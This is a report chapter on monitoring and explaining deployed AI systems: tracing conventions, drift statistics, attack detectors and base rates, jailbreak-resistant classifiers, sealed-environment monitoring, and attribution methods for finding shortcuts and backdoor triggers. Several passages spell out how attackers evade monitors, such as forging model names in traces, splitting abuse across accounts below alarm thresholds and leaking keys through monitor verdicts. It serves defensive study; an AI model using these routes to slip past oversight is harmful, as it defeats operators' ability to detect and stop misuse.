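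After the tool failed, the agent sent the clerk a 60-token message, in which it may have said that the letter was ready. The trace does not include the message text because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording the text of messages and system instructions "Opt-In", so an application records it only if someone enables that option.

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model an application requested and the model that answered, which would help the hospital notice an unexpected substitution. But the application fills in these fields itself, and OpenTelemetry warns that even the provider's name reflects only the software's "best knowledge" and may be wrong. An intruder who controls the application can write the approved model's name into every span, so a trace cannot replace attestation.

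OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they were marked "Development" and had no official release. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the provider, and version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

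OpenTelemetry also asks makers of older software not to switch to the new field names by default. Two services in the same hospital can therefore use different names for the same field. A dashboard that counts requests by the old provider field would show zero for a newly installed service, however busy it was. Monitoring rules that depend on these names need their own test after every update.

### Drift and the population stability index

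Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. It can make a model worse even if nobody changes the model. For example, if a model summarizes a hospital's letters, its inputs change when the hospital opens a children's ward. If doctors adopt a new guideline on which doses a summary must mention, the correct summaries change even though the letters stay the same.

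The second kind is harder to detect because detecting it requires knowing the correct answers. Rao and colleagues list the lack of these answers among the main barriers to monitoring, and cite research that found them "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. Many operators therefore monitor the inputs and hope that a change there will give them enough warning.

A common measure for this is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts inputs into categories and compares the expected share $p_i$ of each category with the share $q_i$ observed recently:

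$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i) \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose that when the hospital approved its model, 50 per cent of letters came from outpatient clinics, 30 per cent from wards and 20 per cent from family doctors. This week the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

| Source of letters | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 × ln 1.25 = 0.022 |
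| Wards | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Family doctors | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 × ln 0.667 = 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

No contribution can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Both shares moved by ten points, but the family doctors contribute more than the clinics because their share changed more in proportion to its starting value. If a category is empty in one of the two periods, the formula cannot be calculated, so operators usually merge that category with another.

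Under the usual rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything above 0.25 is a major shift. These thresholds are conventions from credit scoring, where lenders compare new applicants with those used to build a model. They don't adjust for the number of observations. Even if nothing has changed, an index with $k$ categories and $n$ observations averages roughly $(k-1)/n$ by chance.

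With three categories and 100 letters, the index would average 0.02 if nothing had changed, and would exceed 0.06 in about one week in twenty. A value of 0.063 could therefore just about be chance with 100 letters, but not with 10,000, where the average would be only 0.0002. Under the rule of thumb, both results count as stable. The rule can also produce false alarms. With ten categories and 100 letters, the index would pass 0.1 in about a third of all weeks even if nothing had changed. An operator should first work out the chance level for its own number of categories and letters, then decide how large a change would matter to the people who use the model.

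Many attacks have little or no effect on the index. Replacing the model's weights does not alter the incoming letters, and a trigger phrase in an ordinary outpatient letter does not change the letter's category. A hundred malicious requests among 10 million would shift the shares by at most 0.001 percentage points, which adds less than a billionth to the index in the hospital's example. An attacker who sends many requests can imitate the normal mixture, and a patient attacker can change it slowly if the operator keeps replacing the reference shares with last month's. The index can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a flu season. A rise is a reason to look at the model again, but the index is a poor way to detect attacks.

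### Precision, recall and rare attacks

To find individual attacks, an operator needs a detector that judges each request. Two numbers describe how well it does. Recall is the share of malicious requests that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact malicious:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

$TP$ counts the malicious requests the detector flags, $FN$ the malicious ones it misses, and $FP$ the harmless ones it flags by mistake.

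Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless (9,999,900) | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Recall is 99 per cent, but precision is only about 0.1 per cent, because 99 of the 100,098 alarms are correct and the rest flag harmless requests. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, and the reviewer would probably stop reading carefully on the first day.

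This is the base-rate problem. The detector's error rate is small, but it applies to an enormous number of harmless requests. To make half of the alarms genuine, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. Catching the last malicious request would hardly change the precision. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is useless here because a detector that never flags anything would be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

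A second detector with the same error rates, examining only what the first one flagged, would leave about 98 malicious and 1,000 harmless requests flagged, raising precision to 9 per cent. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both could easily flag a toxicologist's question about poisons.

Operators can also count alarms per account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 10,000 accounts with 1,000 requests each, and a single account sends all 100 malicious ones. An ordinary account would have about 10 alarms and the attacker's about 108, so a threshold of 50 would separate them easily. But if the attacker spreads the malicious requests over 100 accounts, each has about 11 alarms and looks like an ordinary account. The toxicologist, who asks dangerous-sounding questions every day for legitimate reasons, may well exceed the threshold.

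An operator can measure precision by checking a sample of alarms. Recall is harder to measure because nobody examines the millions of requests that raised no alarm, so operators usually estimate it with attacks they have written or bought. The estimate applies only to those attacks, and real attackers may think of others.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Detectors of this kind for language models are often classifiers, smaller models that label text as permitted or forbidden. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes token by token, and can stop it midway. Output classifiers are useful against disguised requests because an attacker can hide a question about a nerve agent in a poem or a code, but a usable answer has to contain the recipe in some form.

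In early 2025, Anthropic published measurements of such a pair, which it calls constitutional classifiers. On 10,000 artificially generated attack prompts, the share that succeeded fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, so a service with 10 million requests would refuse 38,000 more of them, nearly all from people with harmless intentions. They also increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants got past all eight levels of the defence.

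In January 2026 the company described a successor that screens all traffic with a small classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. It reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent in production, or 5,000 in 10 million. This is a large improvement and suggests that two-stage detection works in practice as well as in theory. However, the developer ran both sets of tests on its own product and concentrated on a narrow class of extreme harm, chiefly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The results provide little evidence about subtler misuse, such as a clerk asking for a well-known patient's letters without a legitimate reason, because the wording can be identical to that of a legitimate request.

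### How well operators watch deployed systems

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from companies, universities and US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six kinds by what it examines: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules, and effects on society.

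Participants described problems at every stage. They often did not know what to measure, had no trusted standard to measure it against, and were unsure what to do when they found an anomaly. Logs were scattered over many machines, which made it hard to reconstruct a single event. Some said that organisations had telemetry but made little use of it. One participant said that many organisations do not check whether people use fine-tuned models for forbidden purposes, such as making sexual images of children. Others pointed out that employees use AI services through personal accounts, which are outside their employer's monitoring. Developers of open models usually cannot monitor how others use them once the weights have been downloaded.

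Monitoring can also be poor because it costs money, qualified staff are scarce, and, according to participants, suppliers won't build it until customers want it. Asking users for feedback is cheap, but most ignore pop-up surveys, and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

Workshop participants devoted a larger share of their discussion to how people interact with AI systems than the papers did, while the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. These factors would matter in a hospital, for example, where an accurate summary does no good if doctors no longer open the original letter when they need to.

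The NIST report has clear limits as evidence. The organisers asked people about gaps, barriers and concerns, so it was bound to contain many of them. It does not estimate what share of deployed systems is monitored, or how often monitoring catches a real fault. The remarks are anonymous and come from notes. One participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring is really continuous. Together, the remarks show that specialists find monitoring difficult and lack common methods, which is enough to doubt a supplier who simply promises "continuous monitoring".

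### Logs as sensitive assets

Logs detailed enough to explain a fault are also worth stealing. If the hospital records every request in full, the log contains every patient letter, and a thief can copy it without attacking the sealed memory in which the model runs. RAND therefore lists logs, along with data and models, among the things an organisation must store confidentially in every phase.

ETSI requires operators to log what users do, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic want data owners to be able to verify that the service does not save, copy or log their data in a way that allows later access. A log can satisfy both if it records the account, time, model version, tool and number of tokens for each action, but not the content. OpenTelemetry similarly leaves out message text by default.

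Logs that leave out the content of interactions can still identify people. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. If a log shows that a doctor's account called the tool for ordering an HIV test at 10:14, a reader of the log who saw a patient leave her office at 10:20 can guess whom the test was for. Tools that automatically remove personal details are also unreliable. One study in the NIST review found that they mostly missed the sensitive parts of intimate conversations with chatbots. Even with the name and birthday removed, a letter may still identify a patient by describing a disease that only one person in the region has.

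A retention limit reduces the damage from a stolen log by deleting records after a fixed time. If the hospital summarises 2,000 letters a day, a thief who copies the full log gets 60,000 letters under a 30-day limit and 730,000 under a one-year limit. The limit protects very little unless it also applies to backups.

Deleting full log entries means that some investigations come too late. If nobody notices until September that a prompt change in March removed the doses, the March summaries will already be gone from the log. But if the hospital kept the short records, with a letter number and prompt version for each request, it can list every affected letter and summarise it again from the patient's file. Investigating an attack made through the wording of a request requires the wording itself, so the hospital could keep flagged requests for longer than the rest. ETSI recommends that developers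 document the retention time. It also requires operators to tell users how the service stores their data and whether, for example, employees review it.

### Watching a system that is sealed against its operator

A trusted execution environment makes monitoring harder because it removes many of the signals operators normally use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the hardware disables breakpoints, traces and counters inside the environment. Graphics processors must also switch off performance counters and memory dumps, since an attacker could use them to get around the isolation. Some environments have a debug mode that restores these functions. An engineer with an urgent fault to fix will be tempted to use it, so the key service must never send the decryption key to an environment in debug mode.

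Some useful monitoring does not touch users' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the key that decrypts the weights. If the hospital's service restarts three times a week, a fourth decryption at two in the morning is a reason to investigate. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service disconnected until somebody needs it. These measures help the model's owner detect theft, but they do not show what people ask the model to do.

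The hospital's own application is the obvious place to look for misuse by staff, because it identifies the clerk making each request, handles the letters before encrypting them, and can check whether the patient is on the clerk's list. The hospital can do this monitoring without letting the cloud provider see anything.

Relying on the customer to monitor and report misuse does not work when the customer is the attacker. If a criminal group rents a sealed service running a general-purpose model and uses it to write malware, the provider sees only encrypted traffic, and the group controls its own application and will not report itself. Critics can fairly say that sealed inference gives criminals the same privacy as a hospital.

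The monitor can run inside the sealed environment. The parties first agree on what it should look for, and they inspect its source code. Attestation covers the monitor along with the rest of the software. The monitor then reads each decrypted request and answer and sends out only a short verdict in a fixed format, such as an account number and a category of misuse.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not discuss this arrangement, and it is in tension with their principle that the enclave program should do nothing with confidential data beyond what inference strictly requires. A compromised program could also leak data through the verdicts. With 16 possible verdicts, each one carries 4 bits, so 64 of them could leak a 256-bit key. Customers also have to trust the monitor's rules, because a monitor that flags any mention of a certain politician is easy to build and looks the same from outside as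 a legitimate one. Attackers keep changing their methods, so the monitor needs frequent updates, and each update requires a new inspection and a new approved measurement.

The base-rate problem is worse inside this environment because nobody outside can read the flagged requests. In the earlier example, the monitor would raise about 100,000 alarms, of which only 99 matter. If the environment released every flagged request for review, it would expose about a thousand private conversations for each malicious one. If the operator closed accounts without reading anything, it would lock out thousands of honest customers. A reasonable compromise is to release nothing until an account has collected 50 alarms, and to tell customers this rule in advance. An attacker with many accounts can still keep each one below the threshold.

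Aggregate reporting releases even less, because the environment counts events and publishes only totals. For some purposes, totals are enough. An operator can calculate the stability index for the hospital's letters from three shares a week, without seeing any letters. Rao and colleagues mention Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models, as an example of aggregate reporting. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity, and acknowledge that the tool cannot establish for certain what users intend.

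Totals for small groups can expose individuals. If a clinic has only one doctor, for example, the clinic's total describes that doctor alone. A minimum group size, such as 50, would prevent this, but it would also hide a clerk who looks up one famous patient or a gang that uses a single account. Aggregate reports can therefore show that a kind of misuse is growing without helping the operator find anyone responsible.

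## Explaining a model's design and its outputs

A bank that monitors its fraud classifier can see that the model held twice as many payments this week as last. That count doesn't show why the model held a particular payment. An employee needs to know this to explain the hold to the customer, and so does an investigator who suspects that somebody has tampered with the model.

### Explainability, transparency and interpretability

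In TS 104 224, ETSI takes its definition of explainability from ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary for AI. A system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way that people understand. ETSI prefers the word "explicability" but treats it as interchangeable with "explainability". It defines transparency as being "open to inspection with no hidden properties". Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation, though some authors use it as a synonym for explainability.

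The bank's classifier could have transparency, explainability or interpretability without the other two. If the bank publishes the weights, code and training data, the classifier is transparent, but the customer learns nothing from several million numbers. If the bank keeps all of that secret but sends her a correct list of the factors that raised her score (a new merchant, a foreign currency, an unusual hour), the classifier is explainable without being transparent. If the bank's researchers work out which internal units respond to foreign currencies and tell nobody, they have interpreted part of the model, but the customer has no explanation and outsiders have nothing to inspect.

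A buyer should therefore ask which of the three a supplier means by "transparent AI".

### Static explicability: documenting the design

ETSI's specification has two main parts. The first, static explicability, is close to ordinary system documentation, except that a layperson should be able to follow the main data flows and processing steps. In the ETSI report of 2023 that preceded the specification, the same elements were only advice. The 2025 version makes all but one of them mandatory. A bank might fill in the template like this:

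| Element | Status | Entry for the fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System purpose | Mandatory | Estimates how likely it is that a card payment is fraudulent. A machine-learning model scores each payment from 0 to 1. The bank holds payments above 0.9 until an employee has checked them. |
| 2a. Data sources | Mandatory | The bank's card payments since 2023. The card network signs each record, and the bank checks the signature. |
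| 2b. Purpose of the data | Mandatory | Past payments, labelled as fraudulent or genuine, train the model. The customer's last 30 days provide context for a new payment. |
| 2c. Checks on data quality | Strongly recommended | Staff recheck 1,000 labels each quarter and compare error rates between countries. |
| 3. Liable party | Mandatory | Head of card payments for the model; data office for the labels. |

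The statement of purpose must be unambiguous, complete, precise and well structured. "Detects suspicious payments" would fail, because a reader could not tell whether the system blocks a payment or only reports it. Under element 2, the bank should also be ready to explain why it chose one data source over a similar one, and what it did about bias in the data. Element 3 requires a way to identify who must correct errors in each part of the system, and the bank could take these names from its asset inventory.

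ETSI requires developers to keep these documents current. If the bank adds a second model that examines the customer's location, last year's statement no longer describes the system.

### Run-time explicability: evidence about an action

The static statement covers the system as a whole rather than any particular payment. For individual actions, ETSI defines run-time explicability as a service that runs alongside the system and collects, maintains and validates evidence about an action's purpose and the data that contributed to it. People can later use this evidence to judge whether the action was valid at the time. The service resembles non-repudiation, the security property that prevents someone from credibly denying that they sent or received a message, but ETSI intends it for explaining actions rather than settling disputes.

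| Element | Entry for the fraud classifier |
|---|---|
| RTE-1. Static statement | Version 4, attached |
| RTE-2. Processing between data acquisition and curation | Remove card numbers, test payments and duplicates |
| RTE-3. Metrics that determine changes in learning | Monthly retraining; a new version replaces the old one only if it catches more fraud at the same precision |
| RTE-4. Events to log | Every held payment; every change of model or threshold |
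| RTE-5. Performance target | Precision 20 per cent and recall 80 per cent, on a fixed test set and on live payments |
| RTE-6. Liable party, if different | Fraud manager on duty |

ETSI requires the designer to publish the accuracy that people should expect. A bank can measure recall on live data better than most operators, because customers usually report fraudulent payments within weeks.

The documentation must identify which events the system logs, and each record must contain enough information to identify what triggered the event. ETSI recommends four fields: the time and the clock it refers to, the software versions, the hardware, and the data involved and its supply chain. It also recommends identifying who is liable for resolving the consequences. For example, the record of a held payment could show a score of 0.94 against a limit of 0.9 at 14:03:22 UTC. It could also list model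 4.2, preprocessing software 1.9, server 12, the payment record from the card network, the account history from the bank's ledger, and the manager on duty.

ETSI does not ask for such a record of every decision, because creating and securely storing so many could overload the system. At 10 million payments a day and 10 kilobytes per record, the bank would add 100 gigabytes daily. Logging only the 10,000 payments it puts on hold would add 100 megabytes, but the bank would have no record of the frauds the model missed. Short records like those for the hospital's letters, with just a score and a model version, would let the bank repeat a disputed decision, provided it kept the old models and the payment data.

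A complete record shows which software processed which data on which machine, and an investigator can use it to rule out a swapped model or a corrupted input. It does not explain why the approved model gave this payment a high score of 0.94. For that, the bank needs methods from explainable AI research. ETSI describes some of these methods but does not require any of them.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

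Attribution methods give each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known approach comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. With $N$ as the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ as the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

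Feature $i$'s contribution is the average amount the score rises when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Suppose a classifier scores how likely it is that a photograph shows a horse, and the photograph has two features, a sticker in the corner (A) and the animal (B). With both hidden the score is 0.1. It is 0.5 with only the sticker visible, 0.2 with only the animal, and 0.9 with both. If the sticker comes first, it adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it comes second, it adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Therefore

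$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0.7) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.25$$

The two values add up to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The sticker contributes more than twice as much as the animal, so the classifier has learned the wrong thing.

Calculating exact Shapley values takes four runs of the model for two features but more than a million for 20, so people use SHAP, a family of methods that usually estimate the values from a sample. Somebody also has to decide how to hide a feature, because covering the sticker with grey, blur or a piece of another photograph can give different scores, and therefore different Shapley values.

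LIME instead makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Copies that resemble the original have more influence on the fit. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) applied LIME and SHAP to fraud models because both work on most algorithms without access to the model's internals.

Gradient methods do need the weights. The plain gradient measures how much the score would change if a feature changed slightly. Integrated gradients averages this along a path from a neutral baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

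$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

To compare the methods on the photograph, let $a$ and $b$ be the visibility of the sticker and the animal, each from 0 to 1, and assume the score is $f(a,b) = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.3ab$. This formula reproduces all four scores above.

| Method | Needs the weights? | Sticker | Animal |
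|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | No | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| LIME, if each hidden part halves a copy's influence | No | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Plain gradient at the full image | Yes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients from $a = b = 0$ | Yes | 0.55 | 0.25 |

All of these numbers are correct. Each method measures a slightly different quantity, and Shapley values and integrated gradients match here only because the formula is so simple.

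Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a model's output backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each input has a share of it. In its basic form, every unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. For example, an output unit with weights 2 and −1 turns the input (3, 4) into 6 − 4 = 2, so it passes 6 back to the first input and −4 to the second. The inputs' shares should add up to the model's output. For an image, people display the shares as a heatmap in which the brightest pixels have the largest shares.

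### Finding shortcuts and planted triggers

In the early twentieth century, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed to understand and answer questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them. Machine-learning researchers now call it the Clever Hans effect when a model gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue.

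In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP on two image classifiers that had done well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For pictures of horses, one classifier's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The other's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the second classifier's decision. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, that classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

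They also grouped the heatmaps automatically, so a person could examine a few typical patterns instead of thousands of images. This revealed a second shortcut they had missed by eye. The classifier that recognised horses correctly was identifying aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

The tag works like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. Anyone who knew about it could use it to make the classifier report a horse. A heatmap may reveal a planted trigger in the same way, provided the image contains it. Attribution can therefore help an investigator who already has a suspicious input, but like other tests it cannot find a trigger that is absent from the test images.

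Ordinary accuracy tests are of little use for detecting shortcuts, and a model can even score higher by relying on one. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the happy recordings in a collection of emotional speech. The model's score for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

More recent work has found the same fault in models that other developers build on. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of medical scans. They built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP and trained it on X-rays from two sources. The detector was 88.6 per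 cent accurate overall, but only 75.2 per cent accurate on the more varied source, where it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the patients who did not have it. An extension of LRP indicated that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of infected patients as similar because they had text printed on them. If a hospital built several detectors on such a model, each could inherit the flaw.

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested a detector of manufacturing defects that relied partly on fine detail in the background of each image. When they switched to better software for resizing the images, that detail disappeared, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. An operator would hardly expect better image quality to increase missed defects, and an attacker who knew that the detector relied on background detail could cause the same failure with a change that looks like routine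 maintenance.

### Whether the heatmaps depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two simple tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the second, they trained a model on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the examples. In both cases, a method that explains what a model has learned should produce a very different map from the one it produces for a normally trained model.

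The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map for a trained network as for a random one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that draws the outlines in an image without using a model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for or against the answer, but the overall shape of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation.

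*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a saliency method passes these tests depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

A newer experiment bears directly on the security use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. For the first kind, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a watermark, which made the watermark a useful shortcut. For the second, half of each had one, so it was no help. The third kind never saw a watermark in training. The first kind's score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark gave no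 information, which shows that it had learned the shortcut.

All five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, assigned the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever classifier they explained. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or useless in training accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent. The methods gave the watermark the most importance for classifiers trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect what stands out in the image, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the horse tag.

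*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), by contrast, describes the detection of shortcuts by attribution as "well established" and treats only their removal as an open problem. Given the watermark experiment, that claim about detection is too confident. The horse finding still holds, because the answers changed when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out and pasted it in, and no property of a heatmap could cause that. Their second classifier's maps pointed to the horse on similar images, but this is weaker evidence because the two classifiers were built so differently. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions before measuring them, and the signs changed most when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. A measure that kept the signs might separate the classifiers better.

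For an investigator, a bright patch on a heatmap is only a hint about where to intervene. The evidence comes from covering the patch, or copying it to another image, and running the model again.

### When explanations disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of participants had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which reviews this research, the median rank correlation between commonly used methods was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

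The review argues that many such conflicts are only apparent, because the methods calculate different quantities, as with the photograph above. Before reporting a disagreement, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and hide features in the same way, and that neither result is a rough estimate. Some disagreement would remain even then, since the review cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitively reasonable conditions.

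*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that methods in close agreement can all be wrong, and the five methods in the watermark experiment are an example. A bank that runs several methods therefore can't assume that the results they agree on are correct.

Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations for 93,510 pairs of models that made identical predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the pairs, the rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed for models of the same type, but those for models based on decision trees often disagreed with those for linear models, which add up weighted factors. In a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, so it never depends on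 the other features. In a decision tree it can, because the tree can learn, for example, that a foreign currency matters only at night.

This preprint has a single author, and the exact percentage needs confirmation. The main point is plausible without that figure, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways, and SHAP may describe both correctly. An explanation of a held payment describes the bank's model, so the customer should not take it as the reason payments like hers tend to be fraudulent. If the bank replaces the model with another that makes the same decisions, it still has to repeat any audit that relied on the old explanations.

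### Whether people catch more errors

Even a faithful explanation is useful for supervision only if it helps people notice when the model is wrong. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested this with fraud analysts, real transactions and a deployed model. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy, and adding an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method recovered only part of the loss. The bank could still prefer to show analysts the score and an explanation because this saves time, but it should know that the faster reviews are less accurate.

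Explanations in ordinary language have not done clearly better. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight claims each with the help of a language model. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two source documents. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers varied whether the model was right and how certain it was. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

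Participants in all groups named the source documents as the most useful information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment, found no significant difference between the groups in how often people accepted wrong verdicts (p = 0.307). The researchers had expected the reasons for uncertainty to help. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, so a bank that judges its explanations by user satisfaction could be misled.

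In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a language model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's justification. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time without the justification (127 of 152 judgements) and 80.9 per cent with it (123 of 152). This suggests that the justifications gave little help to people who could already check the answers themselves. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the study does not show that justifications do harm.

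Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges, which allowed them to test many more cases. Judges that had done poorly when they saw only the answers improved a great deal when they also saw justifications. But training a model on people's preferences between answers, as developers often do, can make its justifications less useful for catching errors, which should worry anyone who relies on fluent explanations. For one small model, the justifications had exposed 71.7 per cent of the wrong answers that the judges had missed when they saw the answer alone. After preference training the figure was 60.2 per cent, presumably because the wrong answers now came with more convincing arguments.

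People may also skip the explanation altogether. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that this assumption was wrong.

### Attribution for large language models

Attribution works on language models in principle. Suppose the hospital's model writes "5 mg" in a summary and a doctor doubts the dose. An engineer can hide each of the letter's 20 sentences in turn and measure how much the probability of "5" falls, which takes 20 runs. If two sentences mention the dose, however, hiding either one changes little, so both seem irrelevant. Shapley values would divide the credit between them, but calculating these values exactly would take about a million runs, or 29 hours at ten per second, so the engineer would have to estimate them.

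Each calculation also covers only one token of the answer, while a summary may have 300. The hospital's worst errors are omissions, such as a missing penicillin allergy, which leave no word in the summary to explain. The engineer has to guess what is missing and ask why its probability was so low. A hospital that rents its model usually cannot calculate gradients, and some providers do not return probabilities either.

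The evidence on attribution's reliability comes mostly from images and tables and may not carry over to text. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting the influential words had little effect on how well people judged claims. Hiding sentences in the input and running the model again is still a sensible way to test what led to a single doubtful word. Attribution is much less suited to explaining a long answer or an agent's fifty-step task.

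### A model's own account of its reasons

Asking the model why it wrote "5 mg" is much easier. The reply will be fluent, but it is another output of the same network, which learned from human writing what explanations sound like. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which such explanations did not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer, or were biased towards what the user already believed. They also cite a 2026 finding that the most capable models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, so it would be wrong to dismiss these explanations as pure invention.

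*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that a system can accurately describe a model's internal states in words without explaining how the model arrived at its output, just as the correct answers given by the horse Hans did not reveal his method. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed Hans by changing the conditions, using questioners who did not know the answer.

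A model's own account of its decision can be tested in the same way. Suppose a language model screens payments for a bank, and its output lists the foreign currency as the reason for holding one. The bank can change only the currency and run the model several times. If the model now releases the payment, the currency was a real factor. If it still holds the payment, the account was wrong or omitted another factor that was enough to cause the hold. The ISO definition requires an explanation to name factors that influenced the result, so even a plausible account that fails this test does not qualify as an explanation.

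A model's explanation of its output may still be useful as an argument that people can check. If the model quotes the line of the letter that contains the dose, the doctor can read that line, and it hardly matters whether the quotation describes what happened inside the network. This fits Warren and colleagues' finding that participants trusted the source documents most.

ETSI wants the rationale for a decision to be clear. If a bank logs the model's own explanation for this purpose, it should label the text as model output and store it with the input, the system prompt and the model version. An investigator can then remove the stated reason from the input and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes.

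## Reading a model's internal states

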